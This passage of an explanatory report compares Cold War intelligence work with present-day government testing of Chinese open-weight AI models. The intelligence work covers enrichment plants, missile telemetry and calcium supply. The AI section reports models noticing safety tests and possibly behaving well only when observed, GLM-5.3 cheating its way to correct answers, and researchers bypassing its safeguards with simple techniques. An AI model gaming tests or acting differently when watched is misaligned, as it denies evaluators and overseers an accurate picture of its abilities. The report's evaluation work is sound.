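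On 21 August 1957, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the place the tailor had described. The pictures showed a complex of about 40 square miles, with reactors, a power station of about 400 megawatts and a diffusion plant about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge's. They didn't show how long each part had been operating, which analysts needed to know to estimate its total output. The following year, a defector who had been a soldier in a construction brigade there supplied many of the dates.

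### Estimating power from a censored photograph

Analysts could estimate a diffusion plant's output from its electricity use if they understood its technology. In July 1958, the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. A board on the wall showed the power stations, substations and transmission lines, with the names and meters taped over. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had controlled electricity flows in Boston, worked out what the board showed.

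Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm on the board because its arrangement of transmission lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. He then followed the lines to other stations. British engineers had visited two of them in 1957 and counted five and eight generators, which matched the symbols on the board. Photographs from American balloons showed some of the routes cleared through the forest for power lines. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of one important line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

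In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the Verkh-Neyvinsk plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, about half of what Oak Ridge used. The estimate drew on more than a hundred published references and dozens of other reports and photographs. A U-2 photographed the site in July, and detailed study showed that the estimate was only about 10% too high. A 1961 CIA photo-intelligence report put the whole Urals region's power capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, so this one plant would have used about a seventh of it.

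### A reactor on film

In September 1958, Soviet delegates at a Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy showed a film about a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia." Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how American analysts used the film to study Soviet plutonium production. The station resembled one of the reactors that the U-2 had photographed at Tomsk. American engineers expected the Soviet delegation to keep the film, so they went to the showings, each with particular details to watch for, and photographed the screen.

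The delegates said that the reactor generated 100 megawatts of electricity at an efficiency of 22%. The analysts doubted the efficiency figure. They matched the turbines to drawings in a Soviet journal and identified them as a low-pressure type, which suggested an efficiency of about 14%. This was consistent with a reactor used mainly to make plutonium, with electricity as a by-product. The cooling towers supported the lower estimate. The site had four, one apparently a spare, and according to Soviet publications, similar towers in Tomsk each dissipated 200 to 220 megawatts of heat. Three towers would therefore remove about 600 megawatts, in addition to the 100 that became electricity.

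The film also revealed much of the reactor's design. The analysts counted 2,100 fuel positions on a control panel and took the core's height from a gauge marked to 7.5 meters. Using the reactor hall's windows and the upright steel beams between them for scale, they calculated that the fuel rods were about 8.5 inches apart, close to the 8 inches they expected for a plutonium reactor of this type.

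But they still could not say how much heat the reactor normally produced. It would produce 700 megawatts if the operators recirculated the same water, and could produce 1,700 if they instead pumped in cold water and discharged it after use. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, a year of continuous operation would yield about 230 kilograms at the lower power and 560 at the higher. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) gives about 500 kilograms a year for each of the main later Soviet plutonium reactors, which is much closer to the higher figure.

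### Early estimates and the later record

The 1,000-megawatt estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was good, but calculating uranium output also required knowing how much electricity the plant used per separative work unit (SWU). If the true supply was about 910 megawatts all year and the plant used 2,400 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, it could have made about 17 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium annually. American diffusion plants of the early 1970s needed about 6,000 megawatts to produce 17.2 million SWU a year, or some 3,050 kWh per SWU. At that rate, the same electricity would have yielded 13.5 tonnes, and a less efficient Soviet plant would have made even less. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American intelligence still had reasonably good estimates of the power supply but was very uncertain about the plants' efficiency.

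*The Soviet Nuclear Program*, a summary of an American estimate from about 1961, puts total Soviet production by mid-1961 at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium and projects 285 tonnes by mid-1966. Podvig now estimates that the Soviet Union had made 1,250 tonnes, plus or minus 120, when production for weapons ended in 1988. These totals cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't directly show how accurate the early figure was.

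The forecast increase of 209 tonnes in five years would have taken about 8 million SWU a year. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, puts capacity in the late 1980s at about 20 million SWU a year and says that it had grown two- to threefold during the change to centrifuges. That implies about 7 to 10 million SWU a year when the plants still used diffusion. The forecast was therefore of the right order of magnitude but probably somewhat high, since the Soviet Union would have had to use most of that capacity for weapons throughout the five years.

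The same estimate identified two diffusion plants and a probable third near Lake Baikal. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union built four between 1949 and 1963, so the fourth may not have been running yet. For plutonium, the estimate named Kyshtym and Tomsk but lacked the evidence to confirm any other site, although the underground plant at Zheleznogorsk was already producing. According to Bukharin, American intelligence had correctly identified all the fissile-material production centers by 1965.

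### From diffusion to centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in a tall, thin cylinder. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Because the cylinder spins in a near-vacuum, it needs little power once it is up to speed, whereas a diffusion plant has to keep compressing the gas.

German prisoners and Soviet scientists developed centrifuges together after the war. Bukharin dates the critical advance to early 1952, when Soviet experts proposed a short, simple machine that rested on a thin needle and had a magnetic bearing at the top. The government ordered a pilot plant of 2,435 centrifuges at Novouralsk in October 1955, and it began operating in 1957. In 1960, the government ordered a large plant, which opened in three stages from 1962 to 1964. Engineers stacked the machines in layers, which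 later let them fit very large numbers into the old diffusion halls. All four enrichment sites began modernizing in the 1970s and had given up diffusion by the early 1990s.

American officials knew about Soviet centrifuge research early. The National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) includes a CIA report of June 1955 from a returned German prisoner who had helped with the project and who repeated a colleague's opinion that it would never reach industrial scale. In early 1957, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had played a leading part in the project, gave a full briefing in Washington. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then hired him to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. Kemp writes in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009) that the Soviet advances seemed to make centrifuges a possible competitor to diffusion.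 Time's *Atoms at Retail* also reported that Zippe had built a gas centrifuge for the Soviet Union.

American intelligence missed the Soviet decision to use centrifuges on a large scale. In a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1964, which Bukharin quotes, it judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the Soviet Union had so much diffusion capacity. The Soviet Union completed its large centrifuge plant at Novouralsk that year. In 1967, Lowenhaupt still wrote in the CIA's classified journal that the centrifuge was among the methods the Germans had studied but the Soviet Union had not put into practice.

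The Soviet government chose not to correct this impression. After Zippe patented the design in the West, Soviet officials decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, later wrote that this silence had hidden the industrial use of centrifuges for over 30 years. By staying silent, the Soviet Union also lost the chance to patent its invention abroad.

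### How the electricity signature shrank

A diffusion plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year, using 2,400 kWh per SWU, consumes 2.4 billion kWh a year, or an average of about 274 megawatts. Centrifuges that use 50 to 100 kWh per SWU would need about 5.7 to 11.4 megawatts to do the same work.

| Method | kWh per SWU | Average power for 1 million SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 | 274 megawatts |
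| Centrifuges | 50 to 100 | 5.7 to 11.4 megawatts |

The reduction in electricity use per SWU is between 24- and 48-fold. This agrees fairly well with the Soviet record. Bukharin reports that electricity use fell about tenfold while capacity doubled or tripled, so use per SWU fell 20- to 30-fold.

Suppose a site with 3 million SWU of diffusion capacity, drawing about 820 megawatts, added 1 million SWU of centrifuges. Its output would rise by a third, but its power use would rise by only about 1%. Reeves's estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk had a 15% margin of error, so an increase that small would have been undetectable. Later, when the operators shut down diffusion equipment, an analyst who still relied on electricity use would have seen a steep fall and might have concluded that the Soviet Union was making less enriched uranium, even though its capacity had grown.

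Heavy electricity use was a signature of gaseous diffusion, not of enrichment in general. It shrank when the method changed, much as the computation needed for a given AI capability shrinks when algorithms become more efficient. The heat from plutonium production is harder to reduce because the fission that supplies the neutrons also releases the heat. No change to the cooling system would let a natural-uranium reactor make plutonium without it. A government can only hide the heat or send it somewhere less visible, as Kurchatov did.

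### Centrifuge plants found late

A country that wanted only one or two bombs could build a much smaller plant. In *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, a secret study for the AEC, Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960) designed two plants that could each make 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. One would use 2,400 centrifuges of a German design that already worked, cover about half an acre and draw 3 megawatts. The other would use 1,200 faster machines that engineers had yet to develop, and would need only a quarter of an acre and 1 megawatt. Diesel generators could supply either plant, so neither would need a new power line, and a year's uranium waste would fit in three steel cylinders. They concluded that such a plant would be "difficult to detect," especially in an industrial country.

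The centrifuges in that study were not especially energy-efficient. Each was to perform 3.6 or 7.2 SWU a year, so each plant had a capacity of 8,640 SWU a year. The first plant would have used about 3,000 kWh per SWU, as much as American diffusion plants did later, and the second about 1,000. The plants could be small mainly because one centrifuge separates much more than one diffusion stage, so a modest output takes few machines. A plant that used 50 to 100 kWh per SWU would need less than 100 kilowatts for the same output.

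Later centrifuge programs confirmed that electricity use and building size were poor guides to enrichment. Iran's program, which used Pakistani technology, remained largely secret until 2002, when an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed a site under construction at Natanz. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier, although American officials said that intelligence agencies had followed the project for several years. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall in a former reactor-fuel plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Officials there said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had watched Yongbyon for decades, but, as at Novouralsk, outsiders did not know what had been installed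 inside.

These cases don't show how often secret plants go undetected. Natanz and Fordow both became public before Iran had begun enriching uranium there, so detection did not always come too late. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concludes that inspectors can verify declared sites with high confidence, but that secret production elsewhere would remain possible.

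An observer might do better to look instead for the plants that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges. Kemp (2008) proposes this in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, because leaks from these plants form airborne particles that could drift away. The fur hat from Tomsk shows that traces of uranium can reach the outside world, but the CIA already suspected Tomsk and had found someone who had lived there. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret programs this way, partly because of the cost and partly because simple countermeasures can defeat the sensors.

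Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that policy may have to shift from controlling technology to influencing whether governments want the bomb. In their 1960 study, Levin and colleagues were less confident about the poorest countries. They estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce its first bomb in about five years, but that Egypt or Cuba would need about eight, along with foreign advisers and imported centrifuges. Kemp argues that simpler designs and better manufacturing tools have since made such help unnecessary. If a program still relies on outside help, its suppliers and advisers can reveal it, even if the plant uses too little power to be noticed.

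## Missile flight tests and the testing of released AI models

Centrifuges can run inside an ordinary building, but a long-range missile must be flown before its designers know whether it works. Test flights cover thousands of kilometers in the open, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union closely watched each other's. AI developers test their models indoors, so the closest counterpart to observing a foreign flight test is testing a model after its release, when outsiders can do so themselves.

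### Why a missile has to fly

Engineers can fire a rocket engine on a stand and shake a guidance unit on a table, but they can't reproduce a whole flight on the ground. In flight, an upper stage has to ignite in a near-vacuum just after the stage below drops away, small guidance errors add up over several minutes, and an ICBM's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometers a second.

One success doesn't show that a missile is reliable. If each flight succeeds with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest reliability that the results support with 95% confidence:

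R = 0.05^(1/n)

Ten successful flight tests in a row show with 95% confidence only that a missile is at least 74% reliable, and twenty raise that minimum to 86%. This is one reason militaries keep test-flying missiles that have been in service for decades.

Some states have accepted much less evidence from flight tests. North Korea flew its medium-range Nodong missile in 1993 and not again until 2006. But Pakistan and Iran flew closely related missiles in 1998, and North Korea may have learned from those flights.

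### The plume, the track and the radio signal

A rocket's exhaust is hot enough for a satellite some 36,000 kilometers up to detect. The United States has kept infrared warning satellites in such orbits since the early 1970s. Their sensors detect wavelengths that water vapor in the lower atmosphere absorbs, so the ground appears dark and a rocket that has climbed above most of the vapor appears bright. The satellite data show when and roughly where the rocket took off, its heading, and how long each stage burned. Once the engines stop, the satellite can no longer track the rocket.

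Missile monitoring has produced both false detections and mistaken identifications. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.

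Radar can follow a missile after its engines stop. From 1977, the American radar Cobra Dane, on an island at the western end of Alaska, tracked Soviet test warheads as they came down on the Kamchatka Peninsula. It could count the objects and measure how quickly the air slowed them. Air slows a light, blunt object more than a heavy, slender one, so the deceleration indicates an object's weight relative to its drag. Radar operators could see where a warhead landed but did not necessarily know where its designers had aimed it, so they could not determine its accuracy from the landing point alone.

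The most detailed evidence came from telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile radios to its designers. A test missile may explode or sink, so engineers want readings of engine pressure, fuel flow, acceleration and guidance during the flight. Anyone within range can record the signal, but its channels are unlabeled, so foreign analysts had to work out what each one measured.

Distance seriously limited what ground stations could intercept. Radio waves at telemetry frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so a receiver at sea level 1,100 kilometers from the launch site can't pick up a missile's signal until the missile is about 100 kilometers up. By then the first stage has burned out or nearly burned out. The United States had two listening posts in northern Iran, close enough to follow launches from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, but lost them in the Iranian revolution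 of 1979. It later set up stations in western China with the Chinese government. It also had satellites that could intercept telemetry.

### Estimating a missile's payload

Analysts particularly wanted to know a missile's throw-weight, meaning the weight of its warheads plus the equipment that aims and releases them. They could estimate it with the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a stage gains from its engine, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the total mass at ignition and m₁ is the mass at burnout. Suppose the exhaust speed is 2.8 kilometers a second, a plausible value for a solid-fuel missile, and the stage gains 3 kilometers a second. Then

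m₀ / m₁ = e^(3 / 2.8) ≈ 2.9

The missile is 2.9 times as heavy at ignition as at burnout, so about 34% of its mass remains. If the last stage and everything on top of it weigh 10 tonnes at ignition, 3.4 tonnes remain at burnout and the engine has burned 6.6 tonnes of propellant. The 3.4 tonnes includes the empty stage, so the payload must weigh less than that. If the empty stage weighs 8% to 12% as much as the propellant it held, the payload is between 2.6 and 2.9 tonnes.

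Each input has its own error. Radar measures the missile's actual speed, which gravity has already reduced, so analysts have to add that loss back. They also estimate the starting mass from the missile's size and the density of its propellant. Assuming an exhaust speed of 2.6 km/s instead of 2.8 km/s would lower the estimated burnout mass to about 3.2 tonnes.

Telemetry provided a check. If the engine's thrust stays constant, acceleration rises as the missile burns propellant and grows lighter, so the final reading from an onboard accelerometer should be about 2.9 times the first. Analysts could use this ratio even without knowing the units of the readings.

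### The dispute over encryption

Every rocket produces a plume in flight, but a missile's designers can encrypt its telemetry, the measurements it sends by radio during a test. Others can still detect the signal but can't read the measurements without the key. The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s. This complicated the negotiations for SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty that limited long-range missiles and bombers.

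SALT II, signed in June 1979, allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, among other criteria. The payload range in the example above extends about 5% either side of its midpoint, so an estimate that imprecise could not have settled a close case.

The negotiators compromised on encryption. Each side could encrypt telemetry, but the treaty barred "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this impeded verification. The rule did not list which measurements had to stay readable.

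The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would observe it. In January 1984, President Reagan sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of violations, including encryption that impeded verification. Much of the dispute concerned the SS-25, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union called a permitted modernization of the SS-13. American officials called it a second new type, partly because they estimated its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%.

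Soviet officials denied that their encryption hid anything relevant and asked which measurements the United States needed. American officials declined to say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept and how they used it. The Soviet government could therefore claim that it didn't know which measurements to leave unencrypted. In 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II's limits, citing Soviet violations.

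### From shared tapes to no exchange

The START treaty of 1991 replaced this vague rule with a requirement that each side broadcast all telemetry from its flight tests unencrypted, with limited exceptions. The treaty also forbade other ways of denying access to the data, such as jamming, beaming the signal narrowly at a friendly receiver, or storing the data in a capsule for later recovery. After a flight, the testing side handed over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. START limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, so the other side needed data good enough to check compliance.

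START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and had no throw-weight limit. Inspectors counted the warheads on missiles directly, so verification no longer depended on telemetry. The treaty contained no general ban on encrypting telemetry, but the parties agreed to exchange it for equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. The exchange built some confidence, but each side chose which of its own launches to share and could leave out its most interesting tests.

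Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and in June the United States announced it would stop providing telemetry too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal basis for exchanging telemetry and the ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries announce missile launches in advance, did not expire with it. Each side can still see the other's missile plumes and track its warheads, but neither has to keep its telemetry readable.

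### American tests of Chinese models

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so foreign governments can download and test them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done this. It runs the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compares the results with those of American models.

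CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

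The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a statistical method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

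p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The center rates models' ability on a points scale, where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

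CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro matched American models only about two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. DeepSeek had also become more cost-competitive since 2025. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

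In July 2026, the center evaluated GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek's model and with leading American ones, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
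| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | Not tested | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
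| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test has only 30 problems, and all four models solve nearly all of them, so it can no longer distinguish between the models as PortBench clearly does. The center concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

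Later that month, the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's new Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

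Other tests of Kimi K3 suggested a much smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). The results can both be right, since a model can be good at designing web pages without being good at breaking into networks.

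### Disagreement about the newest model

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, researchers at Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in the comparison, but in an assessment of 17 September CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

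Two sources give similar estimates of the remaining lag, given the uncertainty in the tests, and disagree mostly about whether a lag of that length is safe. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the House's select committee on China, rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The committees relied on the comparison with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models, whose weights are not public, had reached six to seven months before.

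The public may see fewer official evaluations in the future. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to the American center to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The center still published on Chinese models in July and September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government may keep testing foreign models in secret, as it did when it analyzed intercepted telemetry, but outsiders would then have to trust its conclusions.

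### Why open weights reveal more than telemetry

Analysts used telemetry to learn what happened on one flight, along a path the other side had chosen. Testers of an open-weight model have the system itself and can make unlimited copies. They choose the tasks, repeat them as often as they like and change the conditions. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, train it further or remove its safeguards, which costs a few thousand dollars in computation according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

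Around 1960, a traveling Soviet exhibition included a real upper stage of a Lunik moon rocket, without its engine. CIA officers diverted the truck carrying it, opened the crate, photographed the stage and its factory markings, and returned it by morning. They learned how it was built and who had probably made it, but they couldn't test it in flight.

Running a large model takes modest equipment. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 700 billion parameters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at a precision of one byte per parameter, at which the weights take up about 700 gigabytes. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold them.

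The center also downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud machines it controlled, so the developer, Z.ai, could neither watch the tests nor substitute a different model. Testers who use a closed model through its public interface can't rule out either possibility, and the developer may suspect them of querying the model to copy it. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the model came out, and its hosting arrangements limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of their cyber tests. They based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which made the rating less certain than those of other models.

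A model's weights don't show how much computation or money went into training it, so outsiders could study DeepSeek's models closely and still dispute how cheaply the company had trained them.

### How a test can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model by running it badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The center first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to catch such errors. It limits how much text a model may process on each task, so a model might solve more tasks with a higher limit.

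Further training can change a model far more than a better prompt can. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. It also reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. The American center's July scores were accurate for the model Z.ai had released, but they understated what its base model could achieve with a few more months of work. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried to make similar improvements, given enough chips and skill.

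A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research which found that, within months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that notices a test won't necessarily perform worse on it, but safety tests are especially vulnerable because the model may behave well only while it appears to be under observation.

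Other problems make a model look better than it is. If the answers to a public benchmark were in its training data, it may have memorized them. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better relative to American models on the public SWE-Bench Verified than on the non-public PortBench. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, but so would a public test that is too easy to separate the models. Models can also reach correct answers by breaking the rules of a test, as the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had done in some cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Tests on simulated networks can also overstate a model's ability, because the networks may have no defenders to stop it.

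Small samples limit what these tests can show, as they do in missile testing. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and two American models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the average step each model reached is better evidence of the gap than the number of complete attacks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further behind on these long attacks than on narrow cyber tasks.

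Repeated measurements of the same model can differ. The July assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later scores it at 24%. This difference hardly matters when the best models score 57%, but it would matter if a legal rule depended on a 5% threshold, as one did for missiles under SALT II.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI developer can test and use a model without releasing it, and decides later, for commercial or political reasons, whether to release it. Testing a released model can therefore establish only a minimum for the developer's capability, because the developer may have a better model that it hasn't released.

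Developers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. eWeek reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights for two weeks to finish safety work. Both decisions were public, but a company could keep a model for internal research, or supply it to the military, without announcing it.

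Holding models back also distorts estimates of how far one country trails another. Let L be the delay between an American release and a Chinese release of equal capability, and let h be the time each developer kept its model after finishing it. The lag between the dates when the two models were finished is then

true lag = L − h(China) + h(US)

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, L was about eight months. If DeepSeek had held the model for one month before release and OpenAI had held GPT-5 for three, the true lag would have been ten months. If DeepSeek had instead held its model for six months and OpenAI had released GPT-5 at once, the true lag would have been two months. These holding times are invented, and the benchmark scores can't show which case is closer to the truth.

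The May evaluation compared only publicly released models from both countries. The July evaluation added Mythos Preview, which the American center could test with some safeguards switched off. The center had no such access to unreleased Chinese models. A comparison that includes restricted models from only one country can make that country's lead look larger than it is.

Chinese companies could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Foreign testers would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but would learn less and less from them about the models Chinese developers were using themselves.

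## Supply tracking: calcium in the 1940s and AI chips today

An AI developer can keep a model secret, but it still needs chips to train the model, and very few companies can make them. In the late 1940s, the Soviet atomic program similarly depended on a factory in occupied Germany, which supplied calcium for making uranium metal. American and British intelligence tracked the calcium for several years and used it to estimate how many reactors the Soviet Union was planning.

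### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946, a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet occupation zone, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. The engineer was mistaken about its purpose. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that American analysts knew it was for making uranium metal, because a German company had made the metal during the war by heating uranium oxide with calcium. The scientist Nikolaus Riehl and his team from that company were now working for the Soviet government.

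The analysts asked how much calcium Bitterfeld would make, how pure it had to be, where it was going, and how much of it industry normally used. By mid-January 1947, they had confirmed that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tons a month. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium metal a month for radio tubes and about 20 tons of calcium alloys a month for railway bearings. In the United States, uses outside the atomic program consumed only 3 to 5 tons of the metal a year.

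The calcium's purity was more revealing than its quantity. Radio tube makers had accepted 95% pure calcium, but the Soviet order required distilled calcium with less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. Both elements absorb neutrons, so even traces in the uranium could stop a reactor's chain reaction. German industry had never needed 30 tons a month of such pure calcium. By late 1947, an American laboratory had tested samples and found them good enough for reactor fuel.

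The destination took longer to establish. Informants mentioned half a dozen Soviet towns, and the shipping papers listed a series of trading organizations. Later papers listed only a number, which a returning German prisoner identified as a labor battalion at the rail yards in Frankfurt an der Oder, where all special atomic goods changed trains. The best evidence was a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left Bitterfeld in July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Riehl had mailed a letter from Elektrostal, and uranium ore from Czechoslovakia had gone there too. A place that received both ore and calcium by the carload was almost certainly making uranium metal.

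A British agent at Bitterfeld then supplied monthly lists of each box shipped. According to Lowenhaupt, by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviet Union did.

### How many reactors?

Calcium removes the fluorine from uranium fluoride and leaves metal:

UF₄ + 2 Ca → U + 2 CaF₂

Eighty parts of calcium yield 238 parts of uranium by weight, so a ton of calcium can produce at most about 3 tons of uranium. The analysts assumed 2 to 2.4 tons in practice. By mid-1949, they put the stock of distilled calcium at 680 tons, enough for roughly 1,400 to 1,600 tons of uranium.

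By June 1947, analysts had inferred from the calcium that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. After an initial load of 200 tons of uranium, the reactors would use about 500 tons a year. At 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton, they would make 100 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year.

But the analysts also had an estimate of Soviet uranium ore, which allowed for only 850 tons of metal, or 1,320 at most. They gave this figure more weight and considered a single 250-megawatt reactor as one possibility in their mid-1949 estimate. They thought the Soviets could test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and more likely in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

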